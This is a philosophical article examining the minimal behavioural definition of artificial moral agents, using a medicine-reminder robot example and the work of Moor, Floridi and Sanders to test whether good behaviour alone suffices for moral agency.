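# Defining artificial moral agents by how they behave, and whether the minimal definition holds

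## Moral agents, artificial agents and the question of definition

An artificial moral agent (AMA) is a robot or computer program that someone considers a moral agent, meaning that its acts can be right or wrong. Researchers have built systems called AMAs since the early 2000s, including an early one that gave advice on dilemmas in medical ethics, but they have not agreed on what makes a system an AMA. A widely used definition comes from *Artificial Moral Agents*, a survey of the field that Cervantes, López, Rodríguez and colleagues published online in 2019 and in print in 2020. They define an AMA as a software agent or robot "capable of engaging in moral behavior or at least of avoiding immoral behavior". They add that the behaviour may be based on one of the main traditions in ethics but does not have to be.

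This minimal definition concerns only what a system does, so a system could qualify without feeling anything or understanding why its conduct was right. Many philosophers require more than this before calling something a moral agent.

### Moral agents and moral patients

Suppose a family loses its house. An adult neighbour might burn it down out of spite, an infant might start a fire by pulling a lamp onto a curtain, or a storm might flatten it. The loss is the same each time, but of the three, only the neighbour has done wrong and is answerable to the family. The infant caused the fire in much the way that the storm caused the collapse. If anyone is to blame for the infant's fire, it is whoever left the lamp within reach.

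A neighbour is a moral agent, but an infant or a storm is not. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, the philosopher Semler (2025) illustrates this with a wrecked house, where the verdict depends on whether a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human did the damage.

Unlike the storm, the infant is something people can wrong, by neglecting or hurting it. Philosophers call a being a moral patient if its interests count morally, whether or not it can act morally itself. The infant is only a patient, the neighbour is both a patient and an agent, and the storm is neither. Semler reports the usual view that every moral agent is also a moral patient, but sees no obvious reason why this has to be so. A machine that could do right and wrong but had no welfare of its own would be an exception.

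That much is fairly uncontroversial, but it is harder to say exactly what the neighbour has that the infant lacks. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, shows how loosely philosophers have used the term "moral agent". Haksar takes moral agents to be "those expected to meet the demands of morality". Watson takes them to be those who can act competently in moral matters, and adds that they govern themselves and answer to others. Other accounts define moral agents as those who have obligations, or who deserve praise and blame. These criteria don't always apply together. When a child punches a classmate, adults sincerely say that she did something wrong, but they don't hold her accountable as they would a grown woman.

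Semler defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, which roughly means something that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. This is close to the traditional view Brey (2014) describes, in which normal adults have a developed capacity for moral reasoning, others expect them to use it, and they have to answer for acting immorally. Young children, animals and inanimate objects are not moral agents on this view. Of the definitions Semler collects, Watson's is the closest to the survey's, since competence in moral matters sounds like something that shows in behaviour. But Watson's definition also includes self-government and answerability, which the survey's does not mention.

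The storm is not a moral agent because it is not an agent at all. On Semler's account, a toddler is an agent because toddlers act, but not a moral agent, because they have no moral concepts yet. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, a paper from October 2026, gives the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child is causally but not morally responsible for the breakage, although the parent may be morally responsible.

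### What counts as an agent

Philosophers define an agent as something that acts, and they distinguish acting from merely behaving. A person's arm can go up because they want to vote or because a muscle spasms, but only the first is an action. On the standard theory, as Semler describes it, an event is an intentional action if mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way.

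Computer scientists require much less of an agent. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* gives a typical set of three conditions, taken from the philosophers Floridi and Sanders: the program and its surroundings act on each other, the program changes its own state according to rules, and it can change those rules. An ordinary thermostat arguably meets only the first two, while one that learned when its household gets up would meet all three. None of the conditions refers to beliefs or desires. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, a paper from April 2026, makes the difference more explicit by defining artificial agency as behaviour that looks goal-directed but derives from objectives that someone programmed or trained into the system.

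Philosophers themselves disagree about what counts as an agent. Some hold minimal views on which bacteria and simple learning programs qualify. Semler replies that this kind of agency, even if it is real, is too thin to support moral agency, and argues that the AI systems of early 2025 had no mental states and so did not act in the sense that matters. That argument is open to dispute, but either way, engineers calling a program an agent, as they now do with any language model that carries out long tasks on its own, is no evidence that it is an agent in the philosophers' sense, let alone a moral one.

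### Two senses of "moral"

The other word in the phrase is ambiguous too. Helping an elderly woman across the street is moral and knifing her for her money is immoral, as Lee (2004), in *The Realm of the Moral*, puts it, but there is another sense in which both acts belong to the moral sphere, because both are open to moral judgement. In this classifying sense "moral" contrasts with "amoral" or "non-moral". In the praising sense it means morally good and contrasts with "immoral". (Some writers separate "amoral" from "non-moral" as well. Lander University's *Ethics* does so, while noting that dictionaries often treat the two as synonyms.)

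In "moral agent", we use "moral" to classify. A poisoner is as much a moral agent as a nurse, since otherwise we could not blame him. When we contrast "moral behavior" with "immoral behavior", we use "moral" as praise. The minimal definition therefore explains a classifying term by using a praising one.

The classifying sense also matters for machines because many non-moral standards use the same words, such as "wrong" and "good". Lee points out that an answer to a sum can be wrong without anyone having done wrong. Lee also separates morality from law, prudence, etiquette, custom and religion. Helping slaves to escape was once illegal in the United States, for example, but it does not follow that it was immoral. Semler observes that when people say a malfunctioning computer is doing the wrong thing, they mean that it is not performing its function, not that it has committed a moral wrong.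 Likewise, a robot's behaviour may be good merely in the sense that the robot is performing its function.

### Machine ethics

The minimal definition comes from machine ethics, which studies whether and how machines could behave ethically, and whether anyone should try to make them. In *Machine Ethics*, an early statement of the field's aims, Anderson and Anderson (2007) begin their case for the field with the ethical consequences of what machines already do and of what people expect them to do later. A standard example is the care robot, whose builders must decide how insistently it should remind a patient to take his medicine and how long it should wait before telling his family that he has not moved. Builders of such systems needed some idea of what they were trying to build. Cervantes and colleagues also needed a rule for which systems to discuss, since they were sorting two decades of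 proposed models into types. A definition that depended on philosophers first settling what consciousness is would have been useless for either purpose, whereas engineers can observe behaviour in a prototype.

The same issue now arises for commercial models. *Governing AI through character*, a study from September 2026, examines how Anthropic publicly describes the character of its model Claude. According to the study, Anthropic judges Claude's outputs in terms of worth and fault, gives it reasons and authorises it to object, but keeps control of the whole arrangement. Whether this makes Claude a moral agent depends on how the term is defined.

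### Three traditions in ethics

Cervantes and colleagues mention three kinds of ethical theory that moral behaviour may rest on. Lee sorts them by what each takes as basic. A nurse might have to decide whether to tell a frightened patient that his illness is serious.

In teleological theories, which acts are right depends on which states of affairs are good or bad. Under utilitarianism, the best-known example, an act is right to the extent that it tends to bring about better states of affairs than the alternatives would. On this view, the nurse should tell the truth if and only if things will go better that way.

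Deontological theories start from duty, or from the rightness or wrongness of acts themselves, regardless of the results. If the nurse has a duty not to deceive the patient, that duty holds even if a lie would comfort him.

Virtue theories start from the qualities of character a person should have, such as honesty or courage. In many of them, the right thing to do on a given occasion is what a virtuous person would do. An honest and kind nurse would probably tell the patient, and would choose the moment and the words with care.

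Lee lists a fourth family of theories, based on moral rights, which the minimal definition does not name. All four families could well recommend that the nurse say the same words, but they would still disagree about what made it right to say them. Watching her might not reveal which theory, if any, she was following.

### How a definition can fail

A definition is too wide if it includes things it should exclude, and too narrow if it excludes things it should include. Hansson (2006), in *How to define*, illustrates both faults with definitions of the word "Scandinavian". "A person who lives in Sweden" is too narrow, "a person who lives in Northern Europe" is too wide, and "a person who understands the Swedish language" is both.

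Definitions of "moral agent" can go wrong in the same ways. "Anything that causes a morally bad outcome" is too wide because, as Semler argues, it would include a patch of ice on which a pedestrian slips. "An adult human being" looks too narrow because it rules out by definition an extraterrestrial who lands on Earth, speaks English and deals with people much as they deal with each other. Semler thinks such a case deserves an inquiry.

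A definition can also fail in a subtler way, by picking out the right things by the wrong kind of property. In an example of Hansson's, the full professors in a philosophy department happen to be exactly those employees who are male and over 45, but that description does not define "professor". If good behaviour were only a usual sign of moral agency, and something else made a thing a moral agent, a behavioural definition of AMAs could sort every existing robot correctly and still have the same fault.

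How much this matters depends on what the definition is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes descriptive definitions, which are meant to fit the existing use of a term, from stipulative ones, which give a term a meaning regardless of past use. Counterexamples count against a descriptive definition. An actual counterexample shows that the definition is wrong about existing cases, while a merely possible one, such as a robot that nobody has built, shows that it fits them only by accident. Philosophers usually want a definition with neither kind of counterexample, which is why so much of the argument about moral agency relies on invented cases.

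Such cases have no force against a pure stipulation. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Evaluating definitions*, the question of whether a stipulation is too wide or too narrow "does not arise". Hansson agrees that a stipulation cannot be incorrect, but he says it can be confusing or unfruitful, and he calls the idea that one may stipulate whatever one likes a myth. If a writer announces that "believe" will mean "know with certainty", hardly any readers will adopt the new meaning or even keep track of it. Explication, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, is a middle course. It keeps the central uses of a term but may depart from the rest, because the new meaning is useful for some purpose.

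Writers on AMAs have taken all of these approaches, often without saying which. Semler sorts their views into three groups, which correspond fairly well to the kinds of definition. Separatists treat "artificial moral agent" as a label of its own, for systems that work in morally charged settings or for an ideal that engineers aim at, which amounts to stipulation. Revisionists want to change the concept of moral agency so that machines can fall under it, so they need to explain why the change is an improvement. Most writers, whom Semler calls accommodating, keep the traditional concept and ask whether a machine could satisfy it. Semler's practical objection to the separatists is that readers bring the ordinary meaning of "moral agent" to the label, and may end up crediting a machine with a standing that nobody has argued for.

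The minimal definition invites the same confusion, because it can be read as a stipulation or as an account of what moral agents are. If it is a stipulation, any suitably well-behaved robot is an AMA, and the only remaining questions are whether the label is useful and whether people will remember how little it means. Defenders who offer it as an account of moral agents must claim that right behaviour is enough to make something a moral agent, which a single good counterexample could refute.

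## What the definition says, clause by clause

The minimal definition covers "a virtual agent (software) or physical agent (robot)" that is capable of behaving morally, or at least of not behaving immorally. Its behaviour may be based on an ethical theory, "but not necessarily". Which machines qualify depends heavily on how one reads "capable of" and "or at least".

### A robot and a refused dose of medicine

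Suppose a robot looks after an elderly man who lives alone, and he refuses a dose of his medicine. The robot can report this to his nurse or keep quiet. A report may protect his health, but it also intrudes on his privacy and his wish to decide for himself. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, treats such questions about care systems as conflicts between values such as autonomy, privacy and physical health. For simplicity, assume the correct answer is that the robot should report a refusal when missing the dose is dangerous and otherwise keep quiet.

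Engineers could build this robot in at least four ways.

- The fixed-rule robot carries a list of drugs that are dangerous to miss. It reports a refusal if and only if the drug is on the list.
- The welfare calculator scores the expected harm of missing the dose from 0 to 10 and subtracts 3 for the privacy and trust that a report would cost. It reports if the result is above zero.
- The duty-weigher has a duty to protect the man's health, with a strength of twice the harm score, and a duty to respect his refusal, with a constant strength of 6. It follows whichever is stronger.
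- The language-model robot does what a trained model tells it to do. Its developers trained the model on several thousand past refusals, each with a nurse's verdict.

With some invented harm scores, and assuming that the language model has learned the nurses' verdicts on these drugs, the robots behave as follows.

| Refused dose | Harm score | On the fixed list? | Welfare gain from reporting | Health duty against refusal duty | What all four robots do |
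|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin tablet | 0 | No | −3 | 0 against 6 | Keep quiet |
| Hay-fever tablet | 1 | No | −2 | 2 against 6 | Keep quiet |
| Blood thinner | 6 | Yes | +3 | 12 against 6 | Report |
| Insulin | 9 | Yes | +6 | 18 against 6 | Report |

These four drugs are just one example. For any finite list of situations and any way of behaving in them, engineers could copy the behaviour with a lookup list, with a calculator that gives the listed act a value of 1 and every other act a value of 0, or with a duty to do the listed act that outweighs all other duties. A large enough network could also learn the list. The calculator's values would have nothing to do with anyone's welfare, but it would behave the same way. In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) make the related point that however often someone watches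 a machine act, any number of ethical theories will fit what they have seen.

The robots could still behave differently when a drug is not in the table. The fixed-rule robot will not report refusals of a new heart drug until someone updates its list, while the calculator and the duty-weigher need only a harm score for the drug. The language model might or might not report them. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, warn that a system that has memorised moral examples is not guaranteed to generalise beyond them.

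### "Software" or "robot"

The definition covers programs as well as machines with bodies, so the medicine robot could equally be an app on the man's phone. The definition is less clear about which thing is the agent. One language model in a data centre might run ten thousand of these robots and also write advertising copy. If the AMA is the robot, only its conduct in the man's home matters, but if the AMA is the model, the advertising matters too.

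The word "agent" might exclude some machines, depending on how it is defined. Misselhorn thinks it makes sense to call a system an artificial agent when humans cannot fully predict or control it, as with a Go program that plays far better than the people who wrote it. The fixed-rule robot would have trouble meeting that standard, since anyone who has its rules can work out what it will do. But Cervantes and colleagues count cash machines and autopilots as one kind of ethical agent, and a cash machine is about as predictable as the fixed-rule robot. They must be using "agent" in an undemanding, engineering sense that includes all four medicine robots.

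### "Capable of"

Write s for a situation that a machine might face, P(s) for the set of morally permitted acts in that situation, and π(s) for what the machine does. In the table, each s is a refusal of a particular drug, and P(s) contains just one act. The machine acts permissibly in s when π(s) is in P(s). "Capable of" could then mean at least four things:

- Clean record: π(s) was in P(s) in every situation the machine has met so far.
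- Full compliance: π(s) is in P(s) for every s in some stated domain D.
- Reliability: when situations in D come up with their usual frequencies, π(s) is in P(s) with probability at least 1−ε, for some small ε.
- Bare ability: π(s) is in P(s) for at least one s in D.

Full compliance entails the rest, provided the machine has only worked inside D, but none of the others entails full compliance. Moor (2007) illustrates the gap in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* with a "Goodman agent", a program with the millennium bug. It stores years as two digits, so it treats dates after 2000 as earlier than dates in the late 1900s. On New Year's Eve 1999, such a program could have had a clean record even though it was about to start making mistakes.

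A reliable robot can also fall well short of full compliance. If it handles one refusal a day, with an independent 1% chance of error each time, it has only about a 2.6% chance of getting through a year without a mistake. Its errors may also be concentrated in the most serious cases. A robot that handles 99.5% of refusals correctly could still get every refusal involving insulin wrong, if those make up one in 200 and it gets all the others right.

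In ordinary English, "capable of" is closest to bare ability. We can call someone capable of kindness without implying that he is often kind. That reading is too weak here, because a medicine robot that tossed a coin would be right about half the time and would therefore qualify. A clean record is not much better, since a robot that has never been switched on has one. Engineers presumably want full compliance or reliability, but the definition doesn't supply D, which both require, or ε, which reliability also requires.

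Whether a machine's makers can claim full compliance or only reliability depends on the machine and where it works. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues discuss a robotic floor cleaner that might push a toddler down some stairs. If its makers can list every situation the cleaner could face and show that it never does this, they can offer users a guarantee. In an open environment they can't, and the most anyone can reasonably expect is a theory which predicts that the cleaner will generally avoid it. The makers of the fixed-rule medicine robot could check every drug on the market and claim full compliance for that domain, but the makers of the language-model robot would normally have to settle for reliability.

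All of these readings take P(s) as given, but people disagree about what belongs in it. Some would say that a competent adult may refuse even his insulin without anyone telling the nurse. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, see no reason to expect everybody to accept a single account of ethically acceptable machine behaviour, though they note that societies often reach compromises that people can live with. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues make the standard a parameter that represents "our ethical expectations". Whether a machine is an AMA then depends on the set of expectations as well as the domain.

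### "Moral behavior or at least …"

The minimal definition covers machines that can behave morally, or at least avoid behaving immorally. The first option seems redundant. If whatever behaves morally also avoids behaving immorally, then the definition covers just the machines that can avoid behaving immorally. Similarly, a club for people who have run a marathon, or at least a mile, is a club for people who have run a mile, since everyone who has run a marathon has also run a mile.

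Let M(s) be the acts that would count as moral behaviour in s. M(s) may be smaller than P(s), the set of permitted acts, because many permitted acts, such as switching on the radio, earn no moral credit. But as long as every act in M(s) is also in P(s), a machine capable of acts in M(s) is capable of acts in P(s), on any of the four readings of "capable of". The definition then reduces to its weaker half, that an AMA is software or a robot capable of avoiding immoral behaviour.

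This is an inference from the wording, and Cervantes and colleagues do not state it themselves. They may have meant "or at least" to describe their aims, with moral behaviour as the goal and harmlessness as the acceptable minimum. But setting a stricter standard for "moral behavior" does not easily avoid the inference. Even if moral behaviour required good motives or consciousness, a machine with neither would still qualify by avoiding immoral behaviour.

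The inference fails only if something can behave morally without avoiding immoral behaviour. The simplest way to allow this is to apply different standards to the two halves of the definition. Perhaps a machine engages in moral behaviour if it sometimes does good, but avoids immoral behaviour only if it never does wrong. A robot that reported every dangerous refusal but also sold the man's medical records would then be an AMA because of its good deeds. On this reading the "or" widens the definition, but mostly to include machines that nobody wanted to count as AMAs.

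Moral dilemmas offer a better defense of the "or". Misselhorn describes a self-driving car that cannot stop and has to hit one of two groups of people. If every option is wrong, P(s) is empty, and a machine that chose the least bad option might in a sense be behaving morally while also doing wrong. Not everyone accepts that such cases exist. Even if they do, they would justify the "or" only for machines that face them, and the medicine robot, as described, never does.

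The praising sense of "moral behavior" is much more natural here because the phrase stands so close to "immoral behavior" in the sentence. But the phrase could also have the classifying sense, meaning behaviour that is open to moral judgement. On that reading, a machine could engage in moral behavior by committing fraud, and the two halves of the definition would be quite different. This would also fit the philosophers' usage, on which a poisoner is a moral agent. Cave and colleagues find the same ambiguity in talk of "ethical" machines, which may be contrasted with a cash machine designed to steal customers' bank details, or with a car that has seatbelts but does no reasoning about safety.

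The remaining word, "avoiding", could mean more than the symbols express. We wouldn't normally say that a brick avoids committing murder. If avoiding something means having the option and choosing not to take it, then an AMA needs wrong options and some way of telling which ones they are, which makes the minimum considerably higher. Cash machines are again a problem for this reading. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues count a machine as meeting an expectation implicitly when it is unable to do otherwise, and a cash machine that cannot hand out more than the daily limit has no such option to avoid. Since Cervantes and colleagues count cash machines as ethical agents of a kind, "avoiding" probably means only "not doing".

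### "But not necessarily"

The clause saying that behaviour may, but need not, be based on an ethical theory excludes nothing. It is there to clarify that an AMA doesn't need utilitarianism or a list of duties written into its code. All four medicine robots can therefore qualify, although only the welfare calculator and the duty-weigher contain anything like a theory.

Even that resemblance may be slight. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues deny that a machine implements utilitarianism merely because it maximises some morally important quantity. One could say a pocket calculator maximises the utility of correct arithmetic, which has wide-reaching consequences, but nobody thinks the calculator is a utilitarian. A person who is terrible at working out consequences can still be a utilitarian, because he is trying to apply the principle. If this is right, few if any machines have ever acted on an ethical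 theory in the strict sense, and without the words "but not necessarily" the definition might apply to almost nothing.

The survey covers theories mainly because of a question about design. Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial morality*, distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid strategies for building agents that act "as if they are moral agents". Vijayaraghavan and Badea explain that a top-down system starts from principles or a moral framework, a bottom-up system learns morality from its environment without such a framework, and a hybrid combines the two. The welfare calculator is top-down, and the language-model robot is bottom-up unless its developers also gave it written principles. The duty-weigher is top-down if engineers typed in the strengths of the duties, but it could also be bottom-up if it learned them. Cave and colleagues describe a healthcare robot, designed by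 Anderson and others, that learned from examples when the duty to protect a patient's health should override the duty to respect his autonomy, and they class its approach as bottom-up. A duty-weigher that worked out its own numbers from the nurses' verdicts would resemble that robot, and in the man's home it could behave exactly like one with typed-in numbers.

### Moor's classes and the survey's table

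Cervantes and colleagues sort AMAs in a table that crosses these strategies with a classification by the philosopher James Moor. Moor distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent:

- Ethical impact agents have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Even a watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. An aircraft's ground-proximity warning is an example.
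- Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and can work out what to do when principles conflict.
- Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

The cash machines and autopilots in the survey are of the implicit kind. Moor's scheme also includes bad agents. A "spam zombie", a computer that a virus has configured to send junk email, is an implicit unethical agent with what Moor calls a "built in vice". Such malware is as much a product of design as a cash machine, but once it has sent its first batch of spam, it can satisfy the minimal definition only if "capable of" is read very weakly.

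The fixed-rule medicine robot is an implicit agent, and the duty-weigher looks like an explicit one. Cave and colleagues support this distinction with the example of a machine that infers patients' blood sugar from camera images and offers insulin when the level reaches a threshold. The machine solves a hard factual problem, but its ethical problem is trivial because it only has to apply one unambiguous rule. Balancing health against autonomy is not trivial, at least when the machine has to work out the balance itself. Cave and colleagues see this as a spectrum without a sharp boundary, and Moor also allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree.

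A small change in Moor's wording affects how the robots are classified. In 2007 he wrote that an explicit agent will "have, or at least act as if it had," general principles of conduct. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, his restatement of the scheme for a wider audience two years later, omits "or at least act as if it had." Under the earlier wording, the fixed-rule robot might count as an explicit agent for the four drugs in the table, because it acts just as if it were weighing duties. Deciding whether it meets the later wording requires examining how it works inside.

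Dyrkolbotn and colleagues object to having to look inside the machine, because many artificial agents are too complex and opaque for regulators to do so. They instead define implicitly and explicitly ethical machines formally, for a single choice. An implicitly ethical machine treats as permitted only acts that really are permitted, and never treats two ethically different acts as both permitted. If it did anything it doesn't treat as permitted, that would count as evidence of a defect. An explicitly ethical machine groups acts according to their real ethical status, and could do at least one forbidden act without that counting as evidence of a defect.

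No machine can be both implicit and explicit at the same choice. If one were, there would be a forbidden act that would not show a defect. Everything outside Q shows a defect, so this act would have to be in Q. But everything in Q is really permitted, so the act would be both forbidden and permitted, which is a contradiction. This result is compatible with Moor's remark that one agent can be of several types, because a robot might be implicit about insulin and explicit about something else. It fits less well with his suggestion that the difference can be one of degree.

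These definitions also put some of the medicine robots in different classes. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues hold that a machine which computes the best option from given numbers is only implicitly ethical, so the welfare calculator and the simple duty-weigher would join the fixed-rule robot. The language-model robot might be explicitly ethical if some ethical theory predicts its behaviour better than any rival, but not well enough to serve as a guarantee. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues want a classification that an outside observer could apply, but C depends on what the manufacturer promised, which nobody can learn by watching the robot. Robots that behave identically can therefore belong to different classes under their scheme, and also under the table, which sorts machines partly by how they work, whereas the definition sorts them only by what they do.

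### Stricter uses of the same term

Elsewhere in the survey, Cervantes and colleagues use "AMA" for agents that make moral decisions. They conclude that such agents have a long way to go before they can replace human judgement in difficult, surprising or ambiguous moral situations. That conclusion would make little sense if it covered cash machines, which make no moral decisions and which nobody expects to replace human judgement in such situations. This usage is stricter than the minimal definition and closer to how others describe the field. In the 2025 survey *Computational Machine Ethics*, Pagnucco describes the field as integrating moral philosophy into an agent's decision-making process, which concerns how the agent arrives at its behaviour.

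In the later *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues (2025) also quote the minimal definition, at the start of their review of arguments for and against building AMAs, but they add to it. They require a moral agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, to be accountable for its actions, and to deserve praise or blame for them. The fixed-rule robot interacts with the man and works without an operator, but it would probably fail on adaptability because it cannot cope with a drug that its makers never considered. The language-model robot would do better there, but it is hard to see how it could deserve blame for a wrong report. If it couldn't, it would not be a moral agent by their standard, however well it treated the man.

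## Other definitions based on behaviour

Cervantes and colleagues define moral agency without mentioning a mind, as Floridi and Sanders (2004) had done fifteen years earlier in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. Floridi and Sanders argued that a machine could be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, and called this "mind-less morality". Their account is far more detailed than the minimal definition, and it also counts machines that only do harm as moral agents.

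### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders start from the idea that people always describe a thing by only some of its features. An observable is a feature together with the values it can take, such as a room's temperature in degrees. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. In *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, a later restatement of the theory, Floridi imagines overhearing three people discuss the same object. A collector mentions that it has had a single owner, a tinkerer mentions that the engine isn't the original one, and an economist mentions the price of spare parts. They are probably talking about a car, and they don't contradict each other, because each describes it at a different level of abstraction.

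According to Floridi and Sanders, whether something is an agent also depends on the chosen level of abstraction. At that level, it has to meet three conditions that computer scientists borrow from them: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. An autonomous agent can change its state without a stimulus, and an adaptable agent can change its own rules through its interactions. An ordinary thermostat changes state only in response to temperature readings, so Floridi counts it as interactive but not autonomous.

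His main example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie made out of matchboxes and beads around 1961. Menace has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and each box holds coloured beads that stand for the legal moves. To make a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. When the game ends, the operator removes the beads Menace played if it lost, doubles them if it drew, and quadruples them if it won. After enough games, Menace never loses.

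Someone who watches a single game cannot tell whether Menace's way of choosing moves ever changes, so at that level it is not adaptable. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees it improve, and at that level it has all three properties and is an agent. But someone who can look inside the boxes sees that the operator always draws a bead at random and that only the contents of the boxes change. Since the rule stays the same, Menace is not adaptable at this level, and so is not an agent.

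Floridi accepts this result and applies it to software. A learning program can be an agent at the level of users who cannot read its code, but not at a level that includes the code. On his view, there is no further fact about whether it is really an agent.

### The moral threshold

Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as an agent that can perform actions for good or evil. Floridi illustrates this with a hospital seen through a security camera. Two agents treat patients, and both revise their methods based on what has worked. One kills a patient and the other cures another. One agent is human and the other is a machine, but someone watching through the camera cannot tell which is which. Floridi concludes that both are moral agents.

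He uses "moral" in the classifying sense, so an agent that kills patients counts as a moral agent just as much as one that heals them. The minimal definition would exclude a machine that regularly killed patients, unless "capable of" meant only that the machine could have done better.

Floridi and Sanders use a threshold to separate good agents from evil ones. A threshold function takes the values of all the observables at a level and returns another value, such as a number. People agree in advance on the highest acceptable value, called the tolerance. An agent is good if all its actions stay within the threshold, and evil if any action violates it.

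One of Floridi's examples is a futuristic hospital thermostat that monitors patients' well-being and can revise its own criteria for heating the room. Its threshold function is the distance between the patients' actual well-being and the well-being the hospital wants for them. Suppose the hospital scores well-being from 0 to 10 and wants an 8 for each of two patients, Ruth and Omar. If their actual scores are r and o, the distance is √((8 − r)² + (8 − o)²). Let the tolerance for this distance be 2.

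| Time | Ruth | Omar | Distance for both patients | Distance for Ruth alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 8 | 7 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Noon | 7 | 7 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Evening | 7 | 6 | 2.2 | 1 |

The thermostat exceeds the tolerance in the evening, so it is evil. If the hospital had chosen a tolerance of 2.5, the thermostat would have been good. It would also have been good with the original tolerance if the level had included only Ruth's score, because her distance never rises above 1. The thermostat heats the room the same way in all three cases.

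A threshold makes the choices explicit, because it cannot be calculated until someone has settled which acts are permitted and in which situations. The minimal definition leaves both open. But the threshold rule is very strict. A single violation makes an agent evil, which is like reading "capable of" as requiring full compliance. By that rule, most people are evil too unless the tolerance is generous.

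Floridi and Sanders had earlier classed an email filter's action as bad if it misfiled any message, but Floridi now thinks it more realistic to allow a fixed percentage of errors. However, if the tolerance is 1% and the filter makes its first mistake on its 50th message, its error rate at that moment is 2%. Because a good agent has to stay within the tolerance at all times, the filter is then permanently evil, even if it never makes another mistake. Counting errors in batches of a thousand messages would avoid this.

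### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi agrees that it would be silly to blame a thermostat or scold a phone app. He and Sanders therefore separate accountability from responsibility, which people usually treat as the same thing. An agent is accountable for something if it is the source of it and the thing can count as morally good or evil. To be responsible as well, the agent must have had the right intentional states, such as knowing what it was doing. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of systems that researchers have built, treats this distinction as an innovation in how to describe moral agents.

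Floridi supports it with three cases. Search-and-rescue dogs save lives, but to them it is a game. Good parents morally evaluate what small children do, long before the children are responsible for it. Oedipus tried hard not to kill his father, but he was still the one who did it.

Oedipus is the weakest of these examples. He was a normal adult who lacked a crucial piece of information, so everyone already counts him as a moral agent. His case shows that an agent may not be responsible for a particular act, but not that something can be a moral agent if it can never be responsible for anything. The dogs are a better test, but many people would say that a dog can do a great deal of good without being a moral agent. Parents correct small children partly because they expect them to become responsible later, which nobody expects of a spam filter.

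The case for the distinction is partly practical. Large teams build software from components that other people made, and some programs keep changing after release, so there may be no individual responsible for a given harm. Floridi thinks that we should then stop looking for one and deal with the artificial agent directly, by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. But engineers already do this with faulty brakes without needing to call them moral agents. Brey more modestly calls such artefacts "moral factors", meaning components of a network that have moral implications. His term seems to keep most of the practical benefit without extending the word "agent" to artefacts.

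Floridi also answers people who think that a moral agent needs goals, mental states or freedom. He argues that goals make no difference, because one could add goal-directed behaviour to the observables and machines would still qualify. We cannot reliably observe mental states from outside, and he thinks they matter only when we want to know who is responsible. He considers his artificial agents free enough because they could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. A critic will ask what "chosen" means for something without a mind.

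### Who picks the level and who sets the threshold

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) use levels of abstraction to argue against the conclusion that Floridi and Sanders drew from them. They compare the user's view of a program with the designer's, and imagine that a table controls the program. If the program cannot modify its table, the designer's view reveals a difference between the program and a human being. They conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. They hold that the designer keeps strong moral responsibility even if the program can modify the whole table and meets all of Floridi and Sanders' conditions.

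Floridi and Sanders could accept the point about responsibility. They call a machine accountable without implying that this excuses anyone, and Floridi insists that the people who create artificial agents have responsibilities of their own. The disagreement over levels is harder to settle. Floridi says that we can rank levels by how informative they are or how much they explain. But on that test the designer's level often looks better than the user's, since it explains what the user only observes. In practice, if a program kills someone, investigators will want to read its code, and at the level they then adopt, the program may no longer be an agent that could be accountable for the death.

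The best defence of Floridi and Sanders is probably that people might not count as agents either if we inspected them as closely. If a neuroscientist could see every connection in a human brain and the rules for changing them, a person's learning might look like Menace's, with fixed rules and changing contents. Floridi doesn't go this far, and says we do not know whether mathematics can capture all the relevant features of a human. If it can, inspecting a machine's code is not enough to show that it isn't an agent. We would still need a reason for choosing one level of abstraction over another, and the theory offers only general criteria.

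The threshold raises a similar problem. Floridi says that people use ethical judgement to set the tolerance. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), a collection of comments by several contributors, includes the complaint that Floridi and Sanders define moral agency "regardless of who actually decides" what is good or evil, and the suggestion that artificial moral agents are really morally sensitive tools, whose morality lies with us.

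In *Autonomous Reboot*, White raises a related objection based on Kant's ethics. He criticizes "limited behaviorism", which he finds in Powers' work and which treats right acts as equivalent whether a machine or a human performs them. White objects that this reduces moral agency to following external rules and having outsiders judge the results. A Kantian moral agent must govern itself. The hospital thermostat clearly doesn't, since the staff chose both its target of 8 and its tolerance of 2. It is autonomous in Floridi and Sanders' sense if it can change state without a stimulus, but Kant meant something very different by autonomy.

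A defender could reply that people also get most of their standards from others. A surgeon may have to keep her complication rate below a figure she had no part in choosing, but she is no less a moral agent. The defender could add that the threshold only sorts moral agents into good and evil, and does not determine what counts as a moral agent. Both replies are fair, but they do not fully answer White's objection. The surgeon can decide that the figure is wrong and refuse to follow it, and Floridi and Sanders' conditions do not require a moral agent to be able to do that.

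### Doing the right thing "however determined"

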